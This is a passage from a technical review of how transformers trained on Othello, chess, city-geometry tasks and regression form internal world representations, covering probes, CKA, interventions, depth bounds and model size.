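The objective that teaches all legal moves separates the two effects from the other side. It keeps the boards of human games but removes the players' preferences from the training target. Balogh and Jelasity compared the set of moves to which each network gives a probability of at least 1% with the true set of legal moves, and scored the overlap as

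|legal ∩ predicted| / |legal ∪ predicted|

With next-token prediction, networks trained on random games had the higher overlap. Teaching the networks all legal moves greatly reduced this difference, so the missing moves came largely from the choice of targets rather than a lack of suitable boards. But networks trained on human games were still vulnerable under the new objective. The random opponent's success rate against the network trained on the largest human set rose from 11% to 91%, probably because the network no longer played to win and its games ran past move 150.

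### Does the network use the board that the probe reads?

More data also made the board easier to read, but Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that a better board representation made the moves legal. Training the network together with a board probe raised the probe's accuracy on the largest random set from 95.5% to 100.0% of squares, yet the strongest opponent still succeeded in 98% of games. The opponent that chose moves to increase the probe's errors made the probe less accurate, but against the network trained on 10 million random games it succeeded less often overall than the random opponent. It drew an illegal move in 13% of those games, slightly more than the random opponent's 9% but far less than the strongest opponent's 45%.

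They also compared how the two tasks depend on the final activations x. Let g₁ be the direction in which a change to x would most increase the error of the move prediction, and g₂ the same for the board probe. Their score,

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

is 0 if the directions agree and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 networks lay between 0.966 and 1.000, so the two tasks use almost independent directions. The illegal moves point the same way. For the network trained on 16 million human games, only 19% of the illegal moves drawn by the opponent that targeted the probe would have been legal on the board the probe read. In the remaining cases, the probe's board ruled the move out and the network played it anyway.

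This is good evidence that the board in the last layer does not control the moves, but weaker evidence about the network as a whole. Only one weighted sum separates the final activations from the output, and a weighted sum of the pieces on each square cannot determine which moves are legal. A network that uses the board must therefore do so in earlier layers, and a leftover copy in the last layer would give these same results. Karvonen's edits to an 8-layer network fit this account, since deleting a piece at the fifth layer alone led to legal moves 85.5% of the time, while the same edit at the last layer reached 42.5%, hardly more than the 41.0% without any edit. Balogh and Jelasity tested only the last layer, so their conclusion that the board has no causal role in most of their networks goes further than their evidence supports.

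### More games also meant more updates

Balogh and Jelasity trained every network for three passes through its training set, using 512 games for each update to the weights. The network trained on the smallest random set, of 500,000 games, therefore received about 2,900 updates, while the one trained on the largest, of 10 million, received about 59,000. The first network may have had too few games, or its training may have stopped too soon. A fair test would train it for 60 passes, so that both networks received the same number of updates, but Balogh and Jelasity did not run one.

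Toshniwal and colleagues' results have the same problem, since they allowed every network up to ten passes. But they stopped a run when its error on held-out games began to rise, a sign that more updates would not have helped. Larger networks also did worse with the smallest set, which had 15,000 games. A 24-layer network named a legal destination 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the 12-layer one. With 200,000 games, the larger network was slightly ahead. This suggests that the networks were memorising the smallest set, so they were probably held back there by too little data rather than too few updates. It is less clear whether the same was true at 500,000 games, where Balogh and Jelasity made only three passes.

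Claims about variety should rest on the results at equal size and the effect of random openings on a single network, because the extra updates cannot explain either. These results show that a network trained on human games follows the rules less reliably on boards that people avoid, and that it learns not to predict many legal moves that people do not choose. They do not support the stronger claim, suggested by the Othello results, that a network needs random games to represent the board. Karvonen's networks formed an accurate and usable representation of the board from human games alone, and in Balogh and Jelasity's comparison at 500,000 games, the board was easier to read from the network trained on human games. Expert games probably did poorly in Othello largely because there were fewer of them or because the networks trained on them received fewer updates. No one has yet varied the two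 separately.

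## What happens when training mixes several tasks or several sets of rules?

Each network described so far learned from one kind of record, such as chess games or routes through a city. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, instead trained networks on several kinds of question about one fixed set of facts. This design varies the information the training data contain about the world while keeping the world itself the same. Park also gave every network the same number of training updates, whereas the number differed between networks in the chess comparisons.

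### Seven questions about one map

The world in Park's experiment is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. A city's coordinates are ten times its longitude and ten times its latitude, but the network never sees them. It sees only a random code between 0 and 9999 for each city, so the codes give no hint of where a city lies. A program works out the answers to geometric questions from the coordinates and writes each question and its answer as a line of text:

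dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769

This line gives the distance between cities 0865 and 4879 as 769 units, or 76.9 degrees on the map. The network reads the line one character at a time and learns to predict each next character, including the characters of the answer. The last column of the table describes how the cities were arranged in the activations of networks that learned only that task.

| Task | Question | Answer | Arrangement of the cities |
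|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Number | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Number | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Degrees | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | One of eight directions | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | True or false | A diffuse cloud |
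| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Number | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | True or false | None (the network fails to learn the task) |

The networks had six layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and Park generated a million lines for each task. A million distance lines cover at most 8% of the 12.9 million possible pairs of cities, so a network can't answer most new questions by recalling a training line, but it could answer all of them using a map of all 5,075 cities.

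Park fitted linear probes for the two coordinates on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. R² was close to 1 for every task except crossing. A random-weights baseline is hardly necessary here, because random codes contain no geographic information for a probe to recover.

The arrangements in the table come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the coordinates. Networks can therefore arrange the cities very differently even if they all contain the coordinates. Park points out that a linear probe detects only the information the experimenter tests for.

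To compare two networks as a whole, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row of activations for each city. The product K = XXᵀ then has an entry for every pair of cities, which measures how similar their activations are. Let L be the same product for the other network. After centring both, which removes the average,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| |L|)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the matching entries of K and L and adds up the results, and |K| and |L| are the sizes of the two tables. The score is 1 if the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between cities, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged. This is useful because two networks have no reason to use the same directions for the same facts.

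After the fifth layer, the CKA similarity between some pairs of single-task networks was as low as 0.48. The distance networks were the least similar to the others, and even networks trained on the same task from different random weights could differ noticeably. Training on two tasks made the networks much more alike. Park compared networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on inside and perimeter. Their average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the last three layers and stayed near that level with three tasks.

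Crossing is the only task for which the network needed training on another task to form a representation at all. A network trained on crossing alone stayed near chance, and a probe could not recover the coordinates from it. When crossing was paired with any other task, the network learned it, despite seeing only half as many crossing examples. Park suspects that the network forms a representation of the coordinates by learning the other task and can then use it for crossing. A network can learn the inside task alone, even though its answers are also true or false, so the little information in such answers does not fully explain why crossing is hard to learn.

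Park also trained one network on all seven tasks. Its activations, plotted along their two main directions of variation, showed a recognisable map of the world without a probe. The coordinates had become the largest source of difference between cities' activations. This may be much the same change as the rise in CKA, since CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation. For six of the seven tasks, training on that task alone had already produced the world representation, so mixing only made it more prominent and more similar from one network to the next.

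### Why more tasks might leave fewer solutions

Park's experiment tests one part of a broader idea. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even when they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. One reason they suggest, the "multitask scaling hypothesis", is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to solve more tasks has fewer possible solutions. They count ordinary training on text as training on many tasks.

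A single task, such as computing triangle areas, can have more than one solution. If we stretch the map to twice its width and squash it to half its height, every triangle keeps its area, so the area task cannot distinguish the two maps. Adding the distance task rules out the distorted map.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation. The distances between all the cities fix the map, apart from shifts, rotations and mirror images, yet the distance networks encoded it in the least typical arrangement. Additional tasks may help more by forcing several calculations to use the same activations than by supplying missing facts.

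*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives a theoretical argument that representations can converge under a related condition, which is that the tasks together span the space of the underlying facts. Park's tasks easily meet this condition because they are all functions of the same two coordinates. It is much harder to say whether the tasks implicit in a collection of web text meet it.

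Park describes the evidence for the multitask hypothesis as partial, because the networks all share one design and learn only from text. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of different lines. Each network read 42 million lines in total, but a single-task network read the same million lines 42 times, while a three-task network read three million lines 14 times. Park concludes that the variety of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, made the networks alike. Training single-task networks on three million different lines would test this, but Park does not report doing so. A shortage of lines seems an unlikely explanation, since the single-task networks were accurate and contained the coordinates, but many passes over the same lines might still have left each network with its own arrangement.

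CKA itself has also come under criticism. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that a network's size can inflate similarity scores. Once they corrected for chance, most of the rise in CKA with network size disappeared, although larger networks still agreed more on which items were close neighbours. This problem matters less for Park's main comparison, because the networks all had the same size.

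### Adding new cities to the map

If a network stores all its knowledge of a city in one shared map, then learning a new city's location through one task should help with every other task. Park tested this with 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. The seven-task network had not been trained on them. Park then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on smaller, more specific datasets. Each dataset had 100,000 lines from one task that involved Atlantis, plus some of the original lines to keep the network from forgetting the other cities.

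The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning on angles, the network also improved on Atlantis questions in all the other tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about Atlantis.

Park then fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. If two tasks simply combine their effects, the improvement on a third should equal that from the better teacher:

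improvement(A and B) = max(improvement(A), improvement(B))

Several pairs of tasks fell clearly short of this, and all of them included distance. Adding distance lines to the training set therefore weakened what the network would have learned from the other task. The same problem appeared in a network with about four times as many weights.

The activations suggest why. Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new cities in Atlantis. The probe placed them fairly well after fine-tuning on task pairs without distance, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its location in the ocean did not cause the errors. Park hypothesizes that distance training stores the new cities in "hidden spaces", directions of the activations that the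 other tasks do not use.

Park calls a task "divergent" if networks trained on it alone have low CKA with networks trained on other tasks. Pairs of single-task networks with lower CKA also tended, though only weakly, to show less transfer between their tasks during fine-tuning. But distance is the only task Park classes as divergent, so the finding that divergent tasks keep a network from adding new cities to its map rests on a single example. Park also stresses that the evidence is correlational. The experiment still shows that a network can have a clean, readable map and fail to add new facts to it.

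### Two sets of rules in one network

Park's tasks never contradict each other, since they all describe the same map. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied a harder kind of mixture, in which the same list of moves can lead to different boards depending on the rules. They used ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same starting board and the same test for a legal move, but a move recolours only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If it traps four discs, the middle two keep their colour.
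- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour.
- Iago has the rules of Classic but scrambles the names of the squares.

Chawla and colleagues trained some networks with the same design as Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of one variant, and others on 40 million games, half from each of two variants. The games in the mixed datasets were not labeled by variant.

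Since the number of legal moves differs between the games, they measured performance with a score that allows for this:

score = 1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U)

P stands for the correct probabilities for the next move, Q for the network's probabilities, and U for equal probabilities for all moves. D is the error sum from the coverage argument. A perfect network scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. The single-game networks scored between 0.988 and 0.997, and learning a second game lowered the score by only about half a percentage point. The mixed networks trained on as many games of each kind as the single-game networks, so the results show that one network has enough capacity for both games, but they are not evidence that mixing reduces the data needed.

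A linear probe could read the board in every variant. Chawla and colleagues compared the probes' directions, such as the one for "mine" on a given square, to find out whether a mixed network keeps one board representation or two. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. It rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other as well as possible. However, even random directions reach 0.68 after such a rotation, because 512 dimensions leave a lot of freedom to line up 192 directions.

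Interventions give stronger evidence of sharing. Chawla and colleagues edited single squares as Nanda and colleagues had, using each game's probe in turn. Edits made with the Classic probe changed the network's predictions in the other game nearly as well as edits made with that game's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the directions were less alike. If the network had kept two separate boards, editing one should have had little effect on predictions from the other.

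The directions for Classic and Iago had a similarity of only 0.03, no better than chance, but 0.98 after a rotation. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation that turned the activations for a Classic game into those for the matching Iago game. When they applied it at any of the first seven layers, the network then predicted the correct Iago moves almost perfectly. They conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that does not depend on the names of the squares. These results show that the two representations have the same shape, but not that the network saves space by sharing them, because two separate copies of the same board, stored in different directions, could also pass these tests.

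### When the rules disagree

A shared board creates a problem when a record is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leads to a different board in each. The best prediction is then an average of the legal moves in the two games, weighted by the probability that the record comes from each game, so the network needs some information about both boards.

Chawla and colleagues found that a model trained on two games represents squares similarly where the games agree and differently where they tend to disagree. In the last layer, the probability that the games disagree about a square accounted for 95% of the variation in how much its representations differed between the two games. They traced the choice between the games to a small part of the network. The sub-network in the fourth layer responds to squares where the two sets of rules imply different discs, and one attention head in the fifth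 layer passes this information on.

To test whether this part controls the choice between the games, they edited it on records that fitted both and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one. Without any edit, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in Classic. Pushing the network towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Editing the next most important head in the same layer had no effect.

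Disabling this part lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. So legal-move error is a poor test of whether a network keeps two sets of rules apart, because the rules agree on most moves.

When trained on Classic and DelFlank, the network did not keep track of both boards. DelFlank usually allows many more moves than Classic, so a game record that is legal in both is very unlikely to have come from DelFlank. If Classic allows 8 moves at one turn and DelFlank allows 32, a random player picks any given legal move with probability 1/8 in Classic and 1/32 in DelFlank. A move that is legal in both therefore multiplies the odds in favor of Classic by four, and after a few such turns the game is almost certainly Classic. Among 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla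 and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12.

On longer records that fit both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, and some of that may come from squares that are the same on both boards. Pushing the network towards DelFlank in the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, whereas pushing it in the fifth layer hardly changed its moves. The network therefore seems to settle on Classic before the fifth layer.

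This extends the coverage argument from single boards to whole sets of rules. The moves fully determine the DelFlank board, and the network can represent it well on ordinary DelFlank games. But the network gains almost nothing in training by representing it on records that nearly always come from Classic. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and tested only equal mixtures of two games, so it's unclear what happens when one set of rules is rare or when there are many.

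### How many tasks are enough?

Older evidence suggests that a network's behaviour can change sharply with the number of tasks in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of numerical examples. Each sequence has a hidden list of eight weights, w, and each example consists of an input x and an answer

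y = w · x + noise

The network has to predict each answer from the earlier examples, a skill known as in-context learning. Each task is one value of w, and the training data contained only a fixed number of tasks, M.

There are two sensible ways to estimate w. A network could memorise all M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

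where Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best method for the training tasks, but it fails on a new task unlike any of them. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, y lists their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best method if w could be anything the random process can produce.

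Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks, M, while keeping the total at 128 million sequences, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorising formula and did badly on new tasks. With more than about 32,000, it closely matched ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower error in training.

They found a threshold in the number of training tasks by training on more sequences per task. Below the threshold, extra sequences made the network behave more like the memorising formula, and above it, more like ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, or between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller network, perhaps because a small network can memorise fewer tasks. More sequences per task can therefore help or hurt performance on new tasks, depending on the number of training tasks.

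The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes experiments with tasks from a limited region of a sphere, centred on one pole. Networks learned to handle tasks near the opposite pole only when the training region reached about 120 degrees from its centre, well past the equator. This threshold stayed roughly the same when the number of dimensions changed.

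Later work disputes whether a network above the threshold stays general however long it trains. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same effect of variety in regression and two other settings. They model the choice between memorising and generalising as

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−a) ΔL − C

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and a, along with one inside C, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. Adding tasks raises C and shrinks ΔL, which favours the general method. But as long as ΔL is above zero and a is below one, the first term keeps growing with training, so memorising eventually wins.

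In runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks, the network's answers moved towards ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had claimed, but moved faster towards the memorising formula. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to eventually start getting worse at new tasks, though their runs were too short to show this.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. Their networks predicted sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorises the chains without first learning the general method. Between the two, it learns the general method and later switches to memorising. The time before this switch grows rapidly as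 the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. They think that above this threshold the network can no longer store the chains and keeps using the general method indefinitely.

These results do not directly show when a world representation forms. Raventós and colleagues only compared the networks' answers with the two formulas and did not probe for w. Gibson and colleagues traced the calculations inside their networks and found that the memorising network built an internal representation of which chain had produced the sequence. The general network, which handled new chains better, instead looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, without first identifying the chain.

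## How small can a network be and still track a game board?

Most of the Othello networks described so far had eight layers, so they don't show how many the game requires. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with one to eight layers, and either one or eight attention heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. A one-layer network of this design has roughly 3.2 million weights, about an eighth as many as Othello-GPT.

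### What one layer can do

The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, close to the rate for the eight-layer network that Li and colleagues trained on expert games. The larger networks predicted legal moves 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

Hazineh and colleagues also fitted linear probes for "mine, yours or empty" after each layer. These are the results for the eight-layer network, with accuracy converted into the average number of wrong squares per board:

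| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Wrong squares | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first layer represented the board about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers, with about six squares wrong. Deeper networks do better because their later layers correct errors in this representation.

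A one-layer network that gets six squares wrong still does much better than a record of who played where. Garg's baseline for these labels, the best prediction without working out any flips, was 81%, so one layer closes about half the gap between that and a perfect score. Even the one-layer networks had separate attention heads for the two players' moves, as Othello-GPT does. These heads give the network a list of each side's moves, from which it can guess many of the flips.

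The first layer cannot compute every flip from the earlier moves alone, because whether a move flips a disc depends on the colours at that moment, which depend on earlier flips. When the first layer reads from an earlier move, it gets only the move itself. The second layer gets whatever the first layer computed about the board at that point, so it can build on a partial answer.

### When edits to the board begin to work

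Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the networks use their representation of the board to make predictions. They took positions with two possible next moves, A and B. They gave a network the game ending in move B, then edited the activations at one layer to represent the board after move A. If the network uses that representation, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after move A.

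In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They failed in the one-layer networks, but a network with four layers and a single head gave results similar to the eight-layer network's. A network therefore seems to need more than one layer, but no more than four, to form a board representation that affects its moves, at least for edits of this kind. Hazineh and colleagues averaged over only 50 games, so the finding is rough.

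They conclude that one-layer networks represent the board but do not use it to choose moves. The failed edits are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because only a weighted sum follows the network's single layer, as with the last layer of the chess networks, and a weighted sum is not enough to work out legal moves from the board. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, although the probe was almost perfect there. A one-layer network might still work out part of the board between its attention step and the small sub-network that follows, and only an edit at that point could show whether it does.

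A deeper network has more layers in which to use the board after working it out. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-layer network whose first five layers build up the board and whose sixth and seventh work out the legal moves. They fitted small decision trees that predict the activity of individual neurons from the board. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four successive questions accounted for more than 70% of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons.

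They then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of finding these moves. The four-layer result also suggests that the game does not need five layers for the board and two for the moves, even if an eight-layer network divides its computation this way.

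### How many layers should 60 moves need?

An Othello game is an example of a finite-state system. If q is the state (the board and whose turn it is) and σ is a move, then

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where δ stands for the rules. The obvious way to follow a game is to apply δ once per move. A transformer that used one layer for each step would need 60 layers for a 60-move game.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer layers are enough. Their construction represents each move as a list that gives the next state for every possible current state. For example, in a system with three states, a move that leaves state 1 alone, turns state 2 into 1 and turns state 3 into 2 has the list [1, 1, 2]. Making that move twice gives [1, 1, 1], which we can work out without knowing the starting state. A network can therefore combine moves 59 and 60 at the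 same time as it combines moves 1 and 2, without first computing the state after move 58.

Each layer combines the list at a given position with one from further back, so the number of moves it covers doubles. At move 60, the first layer covers the last two moves, the second layer the last four, and the next three layers the last 8, 16 and 32. The sixth layer could cover 64, which is more than the whole game. In general, a sequence of T moves needs

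⌈log₂ T⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 60 moves, log₂ 60 is about 5.9, so six layers suffice. A game of 120 moves would need only one more.

The theorem does not show that Othello-GPT's eight layers are just enough for the task, with two left over to choose a move. It requires vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states, because each list has an entry for every state. There are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill an Othello board with black discs, white discs and gaps. Only some of them can occur in play, but those still vastly outnumber the 512 numbers in Othello-GPT's vectors. The network must therefore use the structure of the game, such as the fact that a move affects only the lines through its square, and the theorem does not establish how many layers that takes.

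Liu and colleagues show that some systems need fewer than six layers, however long the sequence. One layer can compute whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, since attention can add up the whole sequence at once. Two layers can track a walker on a line with a wall at each end. For other systems, no fixed number of layers works for every length if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. That result concerns very long sequences, however, and sets no limit at 60 moves. With the doubling method, four layers would cover only 16 moves, so the four-layer Othello network probably relies on a different shortcut.

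Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that Liu and colleagues' construction uses different weights for each sequence length and leaves out some standard parts of a transformer. Their own construction avoids both problems, but it uses several layers for each doubling of the sequence length and would need far more than eight for a 60-move game. Since trained networks can track the board with eight or fewer layers, neither construction is a good guide to the exact number needed. In both constructions, depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

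### A solution that exists may be hard to learn

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds such shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-state systems, using sequences of 100 steps. For every system, at least one network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences, and the more complex systems needed deeper networks. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the depth a network needs to learn a hard system grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

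However, Liu and colleagues report results from the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell. A single failed run of a small Othello network would therefore be poor evidence that the network was too small.

These networks also had an easier task than Othello-GPT, because their training data included the correct state after every step. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict only one feature of the state, accuracy was still at least 99.6% on all five systems they tested. But when they hid most of the states during training, transformers sometimes failed to learn a system that a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step, learned easily.

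The shortcuts were also fragile. Networks trained to tell whether a sequence had an odd or even number of ones did worse when the share of ones differed from the training data, apparently because they counted the ones first and had rarely seen such counts. Training data may therefore have to cover the intermediate quantities that a network happens to use, as well as the states of the world. The networks also did worse on longer sequences. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) notes that results about what a transformer can compute do not predict which systems it will keep tracking beyond its training length.

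### From millions of weights to billions

Yuan and Søgaard compared small, medium and large versions of their seven language models, trained from scratch on 20,000 Othello games. Legal-move error fell with size on both expert-play and random-play data, and fell more on random games. In chess, however, doubling the number of layers made a network trained on 15,000 games worse, so we can't assume a larger network always performs better with little data.

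The comparison between different models is less tidy. These are error rates in percent, with the result for a model trained from scratch first and the result for one that started from weights trained on language second:

| Model | 20,000 random games | 2 million random games | All expert games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 26.8 / 32.4 | 10.4 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 13.6 |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion weights) | 23.7 / 25.4 | 7.7 / 8.7 | 3.6 / 3.7 |
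| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 35.4 / 41.5 | 10.2 / 7.6 | 5.7 / 7.0 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 34.4 / 30.6 | 8.3 / 7.7 | 4.2 / 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 37.8 / 39.3 | 9.2 / 10.8 | 5.5 / 6.0 |

With 20,000 random games, all three models with 7 billion weights did worse than the smallest GPT-2 when trained from scratch. With 2 million games they did slightly better, and with the full set of random games every model's error was below 0.1%. Yuan and Søgaard nevertheless write that the large models, such as Mistral and Flan-T5, are clearly superior.

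The number of weights is also misleading for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, because Yuan and Søgaard used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. If they also used it for the versions without language training, most of the weights in those networks stayed at random values.

Starting from a pretrained language model usually increased the error. The pretrained version had the higher error in 38 of 49 comparisons, excluding those on the full random set, where all errors were tiny. Mistral was the main exception, with the pretrained version having lower error in five of its seven comparisons. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that what a model learned from language may interfere with learning the rules of the game. Some of the results look erratic, so small differences between models in this table mean little. For example, the pretrained Flan-T5's error rose from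 25.4% with 20,000 random games to 45.0% with 200,000, then fell to 8.7% with 2 million.

Differences between the models trained from scratch on the full random set reappeared when they had to produce the next two moves instead of one. Their error ranged from 2.8% to 5.5% and did not follow model size, since the two worst were LLaMA-2 and the smallest GPT-2.

### Familiar games hide the effect of size

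Walker and Lyons trained their chess networks directly on board states, so their results show how well a network of a given size can learn to track a board when that is its only task. They do not show whether the same network would form a board representation by predicting moves. Their score is also strict. A position counts as correct only if the network gets all 75 of its labels right, including the contents of every square, castling rights and the move counters. These are the percentages of correct positions for transformers trained on human games:

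| Transformer | Human games | Random games, cut to human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 million weights | 26.69 | 12.38 | 2.63 |
| 2 layers, 8 million | 74.44 | 39.10 | 8.58 |
| 4 layers, 18 million | 99.86 | 92.51 | 59.45 |
| 6 layers, 37 million | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |

The measured benefit of a larger network depends on the test set. On human games, doubling the number of weights adds only a tenth of a percentage point, which on its own would suggest that four layers are enough. The larger network gains almost five points on random games of the same length and more than 13 on full-length random games.

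Part of this contrast comes from comparing absolute error rates. The larger network cuts the error from 0.14% to 0.04% on human games, a factor of about 3.5, and from 7.49% to 2.62% on random games of the same length, a factor of about 2.9, so the relative improvement is similar. The improvement is harder to see and measure on human games because even the smaller network makes few errors on them.

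About 23% of the test positions from human games also occurred in training, but the six-layer transformer was still correct 99.95% of the time on the rest. Repeated positions therefore do not explain the high scores on human games. The transformer had learned to track new positions of the kind it saw in training.

How errors are counted matters as much as the choice of games. On human games, the one-layer transformer got 95.8% of the individual labels right but only 26.7% of whole positions. A per-square probe accuracy, such as the 90.8% in Othello, can therefore make a small network look much closer to tracking the board than it is.

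Walker and Lyons increased depth and width together, so we cannot tell from their table which of the two helped. Their results with recurrent networks hint that depth matters for transformers in particular. A two-layer Mamba-3 network got 98.1% of human positions right, compared with 74.4% for the two-layer transformer of similar size. This fits the theory, since a recurrent network does not have to compress a long chain of updates into a few layers.

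Even the ranking of the largest networks depends on the test. Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, came second of four on random games of human length, with 98.7% of positions correct, but last on full-length ones, with 61.2%. Most of its errors in the full-length games were in the move counters. It got the whole board right in 87.4% of positions, compared with 81.3% for the transformer.

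## Do larger language models represent the world more accurately?

Othello and chess networks work out the board from the moves in their input. But the name "Caspian Sea" doesn't determine where the sea is, so a language model that reads it must have stored the location in its weights during training, along with everything else it learned from its text. More weights could therefore help even if the calculation gets no harder.

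A probe's R² could be higher on a larger model for different reasons. The larger model could hold more facts, such as the locations of more small towns. The probe could read the same facts from it more accurately. Or the model could organise the facts differently, for instance as one continuous map, while a smaller model only records each place's country. Suppose a probe places a share k of all names exactly and gives the average position for the rest. If both groups of places are distributed similarly, R² is about k. A rise from 0.88 to 0.91 may then mean only that the larger model holds the locations of three more places in every hundred.

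### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave language models names and headlines from six lists. Three lists contained places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contained 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines, each with a date. The models were Llama-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights.

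They took the activations at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or dates from them. They fitted the probe by ridge regression, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting to the training names.

R² rose smoothly through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. These are the results for Llama-2 at 60% of its depth:

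| Names | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Fall in unexplained variance, 7 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

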